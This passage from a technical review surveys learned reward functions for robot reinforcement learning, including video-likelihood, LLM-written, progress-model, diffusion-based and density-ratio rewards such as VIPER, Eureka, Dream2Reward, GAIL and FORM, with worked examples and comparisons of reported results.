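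Later work has not closed this gap. Yang and colleagues (2026) again collected their expert videos from pretrained reinforcement learning agents, with 50 runs per task. They also used expert videos from a simulator to test their reward on recordings of a real robot arm reaching for a target. They found that it followed the true reward well, but they did not train a policy on the real arm.

In VIPER's experiments, about 50 to 100 good videos per task could replace the reward function while the agent learned. Something still had to produce those videos, so the results don't show that a designer could do without a reward function altogether. This limitation matters little where competent people or machines already exist, as with most household and factory tasks, but it matters more for behaviour that nobody has yet demonstrated.

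### Letting a language model write the reward

Eureka keeps the reward as a formula but automates its design. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of the task and the relevant source code of the simulator, which names the available variables, such as the position of each fingertip. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The system trained an agent on each one that ran without errors and measured how well the agent did the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, its score and a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new candidates. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times for each environment, with five rounds per run, producing up to 400 candidate rewards.

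Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 from another. That makes 24 of 29, or 83 percent, so the reported figure seems to include ties. The researchers who created the tasks wrote the human rewards, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit those rewards, so they were a strong baseline. Eureka used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and current language models would probably write better first drafts.

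Other systems use the same basic idea. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Text2Reward refines its reward code with human feedback, and its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises its search for a reward function as a tree, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward code.

Eureka's main advantage over VIPER is that it needs no demonstrations, but it has other requirements that VIPER avoids. Its reward code reads the simulator's state, and Liang and colleagues point out that most such methods assume information that is often missing on a real robot. The search also needs a reliable measure of success to choose between candidates, which is effectively a true reward, although it can be too sparse to train on. Each candidate requires its own training run, and hundreds of runs are practical in a fast simulator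 but not on a physical arm. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) emphasises this training requirement and proposes a less demanding method that rewrites a robot's control code after single trials.

One advantage of a reward written in code is that a person can read it. If the code gives a bonus for touching the ball, an engineer may notice before training starts that an agent could exploit the bonus. Nobody can inspect VideoGPT's parameters in that way.

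### Models that judge progress

Another way to avoid both formulas and task-specific videos is to train one model on many tasks to estimate a robot's progress. RoboReward takes a video and a written instruction and returns a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues built it by training an existing vision-language model on about 45,000 scored examples. Most available robot recordings show successes, so they created artificial failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not satisfy, or by cutting the video off before the task was complete. For the smaller of their two models, leaving out these failures raised the average error on their benchmark from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

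They then used the larger model to improve an existing policy on a real robot arm, on two tasks that were not in its training data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person judging each attempt | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

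On the drawer, the gap between RoboReward and the human judge is only two attempts out of 20. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general-purpose model that Google trained for robotics, is much larger. This is consistent with the benchmark of 2,831 episodes, where RoboReward's average error was 0.67 points and Gemini's was 0.91. The comparison dates from January 2026, so newer general models may do better.

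Robometer, published in March 2026, scores every frame instead of giving one score per attempt. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. For a successful recording, the target score rises in a straight line from start to finish. Failed recordings have no obvious target scores, so the model learns from them by predicting which of two videos completes the instruction better. In tests on scenes from outside the training data, training on failed recordings as well raised the agreement between the model's ranking and the true ranking from 0.54 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

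On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20 to 70 percent, while RoboReward brought no improvement. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer also makes mistakes. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) includes an example in which Robometer's score stays high even though the robot tips over the bowl it was supposed to place on a plate. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate a competing method, but a reward model has to detect failures like this.

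The experiments differ too much for these successes to show that progress models are better than VIPER. RoboReward and Robometer improved policies that could already do the tasks occasionally, whereas VIPER's agents started from scratch and practised far longer in simulation. A progress model now looks like the more practical choice for a designer with a real robot and a task that can be stated in a sentence, since it needs no new videos and has already worked on physical arms. It also learns from failures, which are not in the training data for VIPER's video model.

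A likelihood reward can specify how the agent should do a task, which language instructions and hand-written rewards mostly leave open. An agent can satisfy an instruction to run, or a formula for forward speed, with any gait that covers the ground. A model of expert video gives higher rewards for the expert's gait, including details nobody thought to describe. This is useful when the designer wants the agent to move like the expert, but a drawback when the agent could do the task better in its own way.

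## What else can be read from a generative model besides likelihood?

VIPER needs a video model that can compute the probability of a frame. Many of the best video generators are diffusion models, which need a lot of computation to do this. Researchers have therefore built rewards from other quantities: how much the model's predictions vary, how well it removes noise from the agent's behaviour, how closely the agent's video resembles a generated one, and whether the scene changes as the model predicts.

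### Why diffusion models make likelihood expensive

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise step by step. Training takes a clean example x_0, such as an image, and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

```
x_i = sqrt(a_i) × x_0  +  sqrt(1 - a_i) × ε
```

The noise level i runs from 1 to N, and a_i falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x_N is close to pure noise. A neural network receives x_i and learns to predict ε, which amounts to guessing the clean example. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts. Many sequences of noisy images can end in the same clean one, and the exact probability of that image is an integral over all of them. Designers usually use the variational bound instead, a lower bound on the log-likelihood that combines the model's errors at every noise level. Computing it takes many passes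 through the network, or a few at random noise levels for a rough estimate, whereas VideoGPT can score a frame in a single pass.

### Low variety in the model's predictions

In Diffusion Reward, Huang and colleagues give the agent a higher reward when the model's predictions from recent frames vary little. The reward is the negative entropy of the next frame given a context c, which consists of the last two frames:

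```
-H(p(· | c)) = average of log p(z | c), over frames z generated by the model
```

Here z stands for the codes of a frame, from the same kind of image compression as in VIPER. The average is over frames that the model generates, not the frame the agent actually reaches next. If the model is accurate, this average is the log-likelihood reward that the expert could expect on the next step. A strange move by the agent lowers the reward only once the resulting frame is in the context and makes the model's predictions more varied.

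Huang and colleagues checked that predictions do become more varied in this way. They had the model continue expert runs and runs containing random actions, then measured how similar the continuations were to one another on a scale where 1 means identical. Continuations of expert runs scored 0.941, compared with 0.901 when a quarter of the actions were random and 0.829 when all of them were. This pattern isn't guaranteed, because a scene in which nothing moves can also be easy to predict, even if the expert would never have left it in that state.

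The entropy has no simple formula either, so the method estimates it with the variational bound. The model generates a frame z_0 from noise, passing through noisier versions z_T, ..., z_1 on the way. The estimate averages the following quantity over M such sequences:

```
log [ p(z_0, ..., z_T | c) / q(z_1, ..., z_T | z_0, c) ]
```

The numerator is the probability of the whole sequence under the model. The denominator is the probability of getting those noisy versions by adding noise to the finished frame. Huang and colleagues use a single sequence (M = 1) with ten denoising steps, which runs at about 86 frames per second on one graphics processor. With four sequences, the speed drops to 46.

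The size of this estimate differs a lot between tasks, so they standardise it by subtracting its mean over the expert videos and dividing by its standard deviation there. The full reward is

```
r = (1 - α) × standardised estimate  +  α × exploration bonus  +  1 × sparse task reward
```

The sparse task reward, for completing the task, keeps its weight of 1 throughout.

Huang and colleagues tested this on seven Meta-World tasks with a gripper, using 20 expert videos per task, and on three tasks from Adroit, a benchmark with a simulated robot hand, using 50 per task. All the competing methods also received the sparse task reward. Huang and colleagues reported improvements over the best of these methods of 38 percent on Meta-World and 35 percent on Adroit. The original VIPER did worse than random network distillation alone, and the version with standardised log-likelihoods also did worse than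 Diffusion Reward.

Diffusion Reward differs from VIPER in both model and reward, so Huang and colleagues also tested all four combinations on the Adroit door and hammer tasks, using the same image compression for each. They conclude that the diffusion model works better than VideoGPT and that entropy works better than log-likelihood. The first conclusion fits their finding that the diffusion model's predictions were more accurate, especially on videos of a real robot.

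The second conclusion is less certain, because the entropy estimate is random and the log-likelihood reward is not. When the researchers made generation deterministic, so that the same recent frames always gave the same reward, performance fell to roughly that of the diffusion model with a log-likelihood reward. Averaging four sequences, which makes the estimate steadier, made learning stall for a while. Much of entropy's apparent advantage may therefore come from random variation in the reward, which encourages exploration. These comparisons covered only two tasks, with three training runs each.

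Performance also dropped sharply without the sparse task reward, although less so on the door task, where reaching unfamiliar states is nearly the same as opening the door. Diffusion Reward therefore guides an agent towards successes that the environment then rewards. VIPER's original experiments gave the agent no task reward, so they were a harder test of the learned reward.

### Energy and denoising error

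Another way to avoid computing probabilities is to learn a quantity that ranks behaviour in the same order. Any positive probability density can take the form

```
p(x) = exp(-E(x)) / Z,     so     log p(x) = -E(x) - log Z
```

E, the energy, is low where x is probable. Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every x, so −E ranks behaviour in the same order as the log-likelihood.

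Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, learn such a function from motion capture, which records the positions of a person's joints. Each example x is a pair of successive body states. A network f(x, σ) learns to approximate −E for a blurred version of the data, which results from adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If x' is a noisy copy of x, training adjusts the network so that

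```
gradient of f at x'  ≈  (x - x') / σ²
```

The right-hand side points from the noisy copy back to the original. Averaged over the data, it equals the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the blurred data. f therefore increases towards the expert's motions, and its value can serve directly as a reward.

Blurring the data gives the agent a useful reward early in training. An untrained simulated humanoid falls over in ways that resemble nothing in the recordings, and a model of the data with little or no blurring gives unreliable values for those motions. A large σ covers them but also rewards crude imitation, so a smaller σ is needed to reward only close imitation. NEAR therefore starts with a large σ, switches to a smaller one when the agent's average reward has risen enough, and switches back if the reward falls.

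Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with the classifier-based Adversarial Motion Priors. The table gives the average difference between the agent's poses and the expert's, so lower is better.

| Motion | Recordings | NEAR | Adversarial Motion Priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
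| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR performs about as well as the classifier-based method with many recordings, but clearly worse with only one. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to NEAR having to estimate the expert's whole distribution, whereas a classifier only has to separate two sets of motions. NEAR came closer to the expert's smoothness on four of the six motions.

Changing the noise level during training reduced the error on the crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94 but made little difference to walking and running, and the reward often dropped abruptly when the level changed. Both NEAR and the adversarial method tended to get stuck in mediocre behaviour when the recordings contained movements and their reversals equally often, because a reward based on pairs of states cannot then distinguish forwards from backwards.

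Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, dispense with the energy function and use a diffusion model's denoising error as the reward. They take a short window of the agent's motion, add known noise, and have a frozen diffusion model predict that noise. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) restates the resulting reward, which amounts to

```
e_i = (predicted noise - added noise)², averaged over the motion features
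r   = exp( -κ × average of e_i / μ_i  over noise levels i = 8, 15, 22 )
```

where μ_i is the running average of the error at level i, and κ sets the scale. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

An example shows why the error measures distance from the expert. Suppose the expert always holds a joint at position 0, the agent holds it at 2, and a_i is 0.5. The noisy value is 1.41 + 0.71ε. Every example in the network's training data was at 0, so it treats the whole displacement as noise and predicts ε + 2. The squared error is 4, whatever the value of ε. If the agent held the joint at 1, the error would be 1, and at 0 the error would be 0.

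Now suppose instead that the expert's position varies according to a standard Gaussian distribution. The best possible noise predictor then has an average squared error of

```
a_i²  +  a_i × (1 - a_i) × x²
```

at position x. This is lowest at x = 0, the expert's average position. It is also a linear function of the negative log-likelihood, which is x²/2 plus a constant. The denoising error therefore shares the main flaw of a pure likelihood reward in this case: it favours the single most probable position over the expert's typical variety.

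Designers usually offset this flaw at least partly by combining the denoising reward with a task reward. *LYRIC* (2026), which trains simulated characters to handle objects, weights the two equally. The task reward determines what the character should achieve, and the diffusion model only has to keep its movements natural.

The method's practical advantage is that the same generative model can be reused for new policies. An adversarial method has to retrain its classifier for each new policy, which requires the original recordings. Mu and colleagues trained one diffusion model on motions in 100 styles, derived a separate reward for each style without further training, and could then discard the recordings. They report motion quality comparable to the best adversarial methods. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes the same construction for sequences of robot actions, with a diffusion policy in place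 of the motion model.

### Resemblance to a generated video

All of these methods learn from recordings of the behaviour to be rewarded. TADPoLe, from *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (2024), replaces the recordings with a sentence. It uses a diffusion model already trained to generate images from text. The system adds noise to a picture of the agent, and the agent's reward depends on how well the model's denoising fits the description. TADPoLe trained simulated humanoids and dogs to move as described, and also trained Meta-World's robot arm.

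The sentence gives the designer only loose control. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to set how much each word contributes to the reward, and that training twice on the same sentence can produce different behaviour. Mu and colleagues add that the motions often look unnatural. This is to be expected if the model was trained on many pictures of people walking but learned little about how one posture follows another.

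GenReward, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, uses a video model to supply an example of the task. The researchers fine-tuned CogVideoX, an existing video diffusion model, on recordings of robots. From an instruction and a starting image, it generates a goal video that shows the task being done. The reward has three parts:

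```
r = 0.01 × cos(agent's video, goal video)  +  0.00001 × F(s, a, g) · B(g)  +  task reward
```

For the first part, the model's encoder converts 16 frames from each video into a list of numbers. The cosine compares the directions of the two lists and is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For the second part, a separate vision-language model picks the frame g of the goal video that best matches the instruction. Two small networks, F and B, then estimate how likely the agent is to reach something like that frame later if it takes action a in situation s.

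Neither part uses the probability of the agent's behaviour. The video model supplies only one example to aim for, so an equally good way of doing the task may score lower because it looks different.

On Meta-World, Wang and colleagues added GenReward to the benchmark's dense, expert-designed reward. The average score rose from 398 with the dense reward alone to 822 on picking an object from a bin, and from 154 to 814 on placing one on a shelf. These are large gains over a strong baseline, but they show a generated video supplementing a hand-written reward. GenReward also did better than the alternatives on the bin task when the researchers used a sparser version of the task reward.

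Another comparison used a different learning algorithm. The first two rows of the table are scores on control tasks with distracting backgrounds, and the last two are success rates.

| Task | Task reward alone | With Diffusion Reward | With GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 640 | 28 | 782 |
| Hopper: stand | 646 | 776 | 821 |
| Adroit: open door | 60% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta-World: reach | 25% | 60% | 85% |

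In Wang and colleagues' reimplementation, Diffusion Reward helped on two tasks and ruined performance on the other two. One of the failures was the Adroit door task, on which Huang and colleagues report a large advantage for the method. Either the entropy reward is sensitive to details of the set-up, or the reimplementation was worse than the original.

Two details make it hard to say why GenReward works. When Wang and colleagues used faulty goal videos in which objects jumped between positions, the agent still scored 574 on a pick-and-place task, compared with 796 with normal videos and 454 with no video. So part of the benefit doesn't depend on the video showing a physically possible way to do the task. The published weights are also tiny. The system computes the cosine only once every 128 steps, so with a weight of 0.01 it can add at most 0.02 to a run of 256 steps, while task rewards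 add up to hundreds. Yet Wang and colleagues found that removing the cosine term lowered performance. It isn't clear why such a small term would matter, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Agreement with a predicted change

A task can look nearly finished even though the robot's last movement was a mistake, such as pushing a cucumber past the plate. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores how the scene changes instead of how it looks. A frozen encoder converts each frame into a list of numbers. A flow-matching model, closely related to a diffusion model, takes the instruction and four frames ending half a second ago and predicts what the encoding of the current frame would be in a successful run.

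Let v be the change that the model predicts over that half second and u the change that actually occurred. The reward is

```
direction = cos(u, v)
magnitude = exp( -| ln(length of v / length of u) | )
r         = direction × magnitude  -  0.3 × (1 - magnitude)
```

and the method cuts off any value outside the range from −1 to 1. The magnitude term is simply the shorter of the two lengths divided by the longer, so moving half as far as predicted costs as much as moving twice as far.

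| What happened | Direction | Magnitude | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, twice as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Predicted distance, opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Almost no change | any | about 0 | about −0.3 |

The last row shows an important difference from a likelihood reward. A video model often assigns fairly high probability to a frame almost identical to the previous one, so a likelihood reward can score a stalled robot well. Here, the stalled robot gets a negative reward whenever the model predicts movement.

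One drawback of the method is that it always starts from the same noise, so it makes only one prediction for each situation. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, the reward favours whichever side the model happens to predict, whereas a likelihood reward could accept both.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on videos of people using their hands and recordings of many kinds of robot, all showing successful behaviour. They then froze it and compared it mainly with two models that estimate progress, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine. On quality-rated recordings of 40 robot tasks, it gave below-neutral rewards to 74.5 percent of the steps in poor attempts, compared with 41.3 percent for Robometer and 6.1 percent for Robo-Dopamine. Its rewards also depended least on elapsed time, which suggests that they reflect what the robot does and not just how long it has been working.

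The test for reward exploitation used two simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO set, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Agents learned from scratch with either Dream2Reward or Robo-Dopamine as their reward. They reached nearly full success on both tasks with Dream2Reward and solved neither with Robo-Dopamine.

On the microwave task, Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 20 percent of evaluation checkpoints with the highest learned reward. The true success rate at those checkpoints was 100 percent for Dream2Reward and 0.5 percent for Robo-Dopamine, whose agents had learned to earn a high reward without closing the microwave. Robo-Dopamine is a progress model, and the researchers didn't train agents on a likelihood reward in this experiment, so it doesn't show that Dream2Reward is harder to exploit than VIPER.

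Zhang and colleagues tested the reward models on a real robot arm, using stored data instead of fresh practice. For each of four tasks, they combined 50 human demonstrations with 50 attempts by an existing policy and had each reward model score every step. They then trained a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of an action, on each model's scores and used it to guide the policy. The policy succeeded in 34 of 200 attempts without guidance, 45 with Robo-Dopamine's scores, 56 with Robometer's and 69 with Dream2Reward's. Dream2Reward's improvement over the unguided policy is much too large to be due to chance, but its lead over Robometer could be.

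### The same model with a different reward

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison between agreement with a predicted change and denoising error. They first assembled 400 recordings from the same four real-robot tasks, 234 of successes and 166 of failures, and averaged the reward over each recording. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Dream2Reward scored 0.95, Robometer 0.93 and Robo-Dopamine 0.41.

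These figures are less impressive than they look, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while every failure came from the robot's policy. A reward that ranked every human demonstration above all the policy's attempts, and ordered the policy's attempts at random, would score 0.93 without measuring success. Dream2Reward scored 0.92 with direction alone and 0.92 with magnitude alone, while the full reward without the written instruction scored 0.80.

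Zhang and colleagues then kept the same trained model but replaced the comparison of changes with denoising energy, which measures how well the model's denoising accounts for the frame that actually occurred. The AUC over all 400 recordings fell from 0.95 to 0.458. The average of the per-task AUCs was 0.273, so failures usually scored better than successes on the same task. One possible reason is that many failed attempts ended in a stall, and a scene that has stopped changing may be easy to denoise.

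The control covers only one model and four tasks, ranks existing recordings instead of training an agent, and doesn't test VIPER's log-likelihood directly. NEAR and SMP also show that energies and denoising errors can work well on body positions from motion capture, which include no background or appearance to predict. But the same parameters produced both of the control's results on the same recordings, so the difference cannot come from how well the model had learned to predict, and good prediction alone is not enough to give a good reward.

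## What changes when the agent's own behaviour is modelled too?

A density-ratio reward starts from the likelihood reward and subtracts a second term, which measures how probable the frame already is when the agent is in control:

```
r_t = log p_expert(x_{t+1} | x_1, ..., x_t)  -  log p_agent(x_{t+1} | x_1, ..., x_t)
```

Subtracting log p_agent from log p_expert gives the logarithm of the density ratio, p_expert / p_agent. With this difference as the reward, the total reward per run, averaged over the agent's runs, is −KL(p_agent || p_expert), so the −log p_agent term supplies the entropy that a pure likelihood reward leaves out. The highest possible average is zero, which the agent reaches only by matching the expert exactly.

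### Drive or wait, with the ratio

The driver at the junction waits 20 percent of the time and otherwise drives on into one of 16 equally probable scenes, so each driving scene has probability 0.8/16 = 0.05. If the agent drives on half the time, it produces each driving scene with probability 0.5/16 = 0.03125. The reward for a driving scene is then ln(0.05/0.03125), or 0.47.

| How often the agent drives | Reward for a driving scene | Reward for waiting | Average reward |
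|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.12 | 0.69 | −0.04 |

The predictable outcome no longer gets a higher reward just for being predictable. Driving spreads the expert's probability over 16 scenes, but it spreads the agent's in the same way, so the factor of 16 cancels. The reward is now higher for driving if the agent drives less often than the expert, and higher for waiting if it drives more often.

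This only works if designers update the reward as the agent's behaviour changes. If they froze the rewards in the first row, the agent would learn to drive every time, earning an average reward of 0.47. An updated reward would then be −0.22 for driving and very high for waiting, because the agent had stopped waiting, and the agent could switch to waiting every time. So designers alternate between small updates to the policy and small updates to the estimate of the agent's behaviour.

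Each policy update can treat the current rewards as fixed, even though they depend on the policy. Changing the policy also changes log p_agent, but that change averages to zero over the agent's own behaviour because probabilities always add up to 1. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a reward of this kind, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise it.

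### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A designer can estimate the ratio without computing either probability. The usual method is to train a classifier on equal numbers of examples from the expert and the agent. Let D(x) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that example x came from the expert. If the expert produces x with probability p and the agent produces it with probability q, the best possible estimate is p/(p + q), a result that *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) restates. It follows that

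```
log D(x) - log(1 - D(x))  =  log p - log q
```

When the agent drives half the time, the best classifier gives each driving scene a D of 0.05/0.08125, or 0.615. The ratio 0.615/0.385 is 1.6, and its logarithm is 0.47, as in the table.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built the method known as GAIL on such a classifier. GAIL compares occupancy, meaning how often the expert and the agent encounter each combination of a state s and an action a, with later steps counting for less. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the classifier's objective as

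```
maximise   E_expert[ log D(s, a) ]  +  E_agent[ log(1 - D(s, a)) ]
```

(Some papers define D as the probability that the example came from the agent, which swaps D and 1 − D.) In each cycle, the agent collects runs, the classifier takes a training step to separate them from the expert's, and the policy takes a step towards behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert. Ho and Ermon show that, with the best classifier, the policy is minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's distributions, which adds the KL divergences of the two from their average. Like the KL divergence, it is zero only when the distributions are equal.

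GAIL needs a record of the expert's actions. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not, because its classifier takes pairs of successive states as input. AMP therefore suits motion capture and video. Training otherwise alternates between the policy and the classifier, as in GAIL.

Once the agent matches the expert, even the best classifier cannot tell the two apart, so D is 0.5 everywhere and every behaviour gets the same reward. The final classifier is therefore no use for training another agent from scratch. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the related point that matching where the expert goes does not determine a value function, which estimates the future reward from each situation.

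The classifier is also less useful early in training, when the agent behaves nothing like the expert. Any consistent difference is then enough to separate the two, so the classifier can give D close to 0 for everything the agent does and score a near miss hardly any higher than a fall. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness, because it takes its maximum value whenever two distributions don't overlap, however close together they are.

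The classifier may also use a difference that has nothing to do with the task. Escontrela and colleagues trained one version of AMP with expert videos of a single task and another with expert videos of every task in the suite. They found a drastic gap in performance, and suggest that the classifier may have labelled every frame of the current task as the agent's. The density ratio makes this plausible. If the expert videos cover 15 tasks equally and the agent practises only one, frames of that task are 15 times as common in the agent's data as in the expert's, even if the agent imitates perfectly. The classifier can then label most frames correctly just by recognising the task.

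### Two predictive models in place of a classifier

Jaegle and colleagues' method, FORM (future observation reward model), does not use a classifier. They fit one model to the expert's observations and freeze it. A second model of the same design learns to predict the agent's observations and keeps training as the agent practises. Neither model receives the actions. The reward is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each new observation given the previous one.

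Using only these conditional probabilities makes FORM less sensitive to irrelevant details. A classifier that compares pairs of observations estimates the sum of two terms, and FORM keeps only the first:

```
log [ p_expert(x_t | x_{t-1}) / p_agent(x_t | x_{t-1}) ]
    +  log [ p_expert(x_{t-1}) / p_agent(x_{t-1}) ]
```

If the agent practises in a room that never appears in the expert data, the second term is hugely negative whatever the agent does, and it can outweigh the first. FORM uses the expert model only to predict what should come next, given that the agent is already in this room.

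To test this, Jaegle and colleagues appended a pattern of 8 or 16 random binary digits, fixed throughout each run, to the observations in DeepMind Control Suite tasks. The expert's runs drew their patterns from a limited pool, while the agent's could have any pattern. With 8 digits and a pool of 10, at most 10 of the 256 possible patterns appeared in the expert data. FORM maintained its performance, while GAIfO, the version of GAIL that works without actions, did much worse, even with a gradient penalty, which keeps the classifier's output from changing too abruptly. With 16 digits, GAIfO's performance was already degraded with a pool of 100, while FORM still did well on every task except making a simulated humanoid stand.

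This kind of distraction suits FORM because the pattern never changes. Both of FORM's models can learn to copy it from the previous observation, and its effect on the reward then cancels. A background that changed unpredictably at every step would be a harder test, since the expert model might give each new pattern a low probability.

Without distractions, the classifier did at least as well as FORM, but only with the gradient penalty. The table gives average scores for five of the 13 tasks.

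| Task | Expert | GAIfO | GAIfO with gradient penalty | FORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: hard | 981 | 819 | 784 | 957 |
| Cheetah: run | 931 | 608 | 921 | 828 |
| Walker: walk | 983 | 977 | 982 | 978 |
| Humanoid: stand | 906 | 5 | 856 | 705 |
| Humanoid: run | 737 | 1 | 683 | 691 |

Across all 13 tasks, GAIfO with the penalty had the higher average on eight and FORM on four, with one tie, though many of the differences were tiny. GAIfO without the penalty failed completely on the humanoid, which shows how much a comparison can depend on how carefully the baseline is set up. Jaegle and colleagues were more careful than most. They gave the classifier and the predictive models nearly the same network, used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both, and tuned the penalty.

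They describe FORM as non-adversarial, because they derive it from a KL divergence instead of from a game between two players. Some competition remains, however. Since the second model only approximates the agent's behaviour, the average reward is really

```
-KL(agent || expert)  +  KL(agent || model of the agent)
```

The agent can raise the second term by doing things its own model does not yet predict, but training that model lowers the term. FORM's practical advantage is that each model has a simple prediction task and the expert model stays fixed.

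FORM has drawbacks too. The designer has to train the expert model before the agent can start learning. Jaegle and colleagues found that the model's likelihood on the training data poorly predicted the agent's later performance, so they had to train an agent to find out whether the expert model was any good. Their experiments also used 1,000 expert runs per task, and observations of at most 78 numbers describing the body, not images.

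### Ratios from denoising errors

A diffusion model's error at removing noise can stand in for the negative log-likelihood, so the difference between two denoising errors can stand in for the log density ratio. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use this in a method called DRAIL. They give one diffusion model a state and action with added noise, together with a label that says "expert" or "agent". Let L_expert and L_agent be its errors under the two labels. Then

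```
D = sigmoid(L_agent - L_expert)
r = log D - log(1 - D)  =  L_agent - L_expert
```

where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model trains as a classifier, raising D on the expert's data and lowering it on the agent's. Lai and colleagues argue that this gives a smoother reward than an ordinary classifier. In an illustration with a one-dimensional state and action, GAIL's reward was narrow and uninformative away from the expert's data, while DRAIL's declined gradually.

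An earlier method, *DiffAIL* (2023), also uses denoising error in a classifier but gives the model no label, so it has no separate estimate for the agent. DRAIL did better on five of six tasks. In one task, a robot arm pushes a block. When the starting positions and goals were twice as noisy as in the expert data, DRAIL succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Diffusion Policy, which clones the expert's actions with a diffusion model, succeeded about 79 percent of the time. DiffAIL succeeded only about 41 percent of the time because some of its training runs failed outright. With a tenth of the expert data, DRAIL still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on the original version of the task, while the other adversarial methods fell below 50 percent.

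*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to expert data without actions. Its model, DIFO, removes noise from the next state given the current one. DIFO is trained partly as a classifier and partly as an ordinary diffusion model of the expert, which keeps the expert error meaningful as an estimate of likelihood. On a maze task for a four-legged robot, reducing the expert runs from 200 to 50 lowered DIFO's success rate from 80 to 70 percent. The best of the other methods at 200 runs, an adversarial one, fell to 20 percent.

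DIFO also provides the most direct comparison between a frozen and a co-trained reward. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the expert data alone, froze it, and used its negative denoising error as the reward. Agents trained with this reward learned poorly on most of the eight tasks, except for closing a drawer. In a separate test on two tasks, DIFO failed to learn when they removed the classification part of its training, while removing the ordinary diffusion part made it only slightly worse. They conclude that a model needs examples of the agent's behaviour to stop the agent from exploiting it. But the frozen version had no exploration bonus and, for some tasks, very little expert data (five demonstrations of opening a microwave, for example), so the result is stronger evidence against using a denoising reward alone than against VIPER.

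*Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SMILING, which is closer to FORM. SMILING fits a diffusion model to the expert's states and freezes it, then repeatedly fits a second one to the agent's states. Both models learn only to predict noise, not to classify states. The reward for a state is the agent model's error minus the expert model's error.

A frozen denoising reward is highest at the single most probable position, and the second model corrects this. In the earlier example of a joint whose position follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with a_i = 0.5, the expert model's error is lowest, at 0.25, when the agent holds the joint still at position 0. A model of that motionless agent predicts the noise perfectly, with an error of 0, so SMILING's reward for standing still is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If the agent varies its position as the expert does,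 the two models make the same errors and the reward is zero.

Wu and colleagues present the policy and the second model as players in a zero-sum game, although they train the model by ordinary regression. They fit it to states from all the earlier policies, which keeps it from changing abruptly. Their guarantee applies to an agent that starts each run by picking a policy from training at random. For a given level of error in the models and the policy search, the gap between this agent's performance and the expert's grows at most linearly with the length of a run. The part of the gap due to limited expert data shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of expert samples when either the expert's or the agent's results vary little from run to run. This is faster than the inverse square root rate typical of earlier guarantees.

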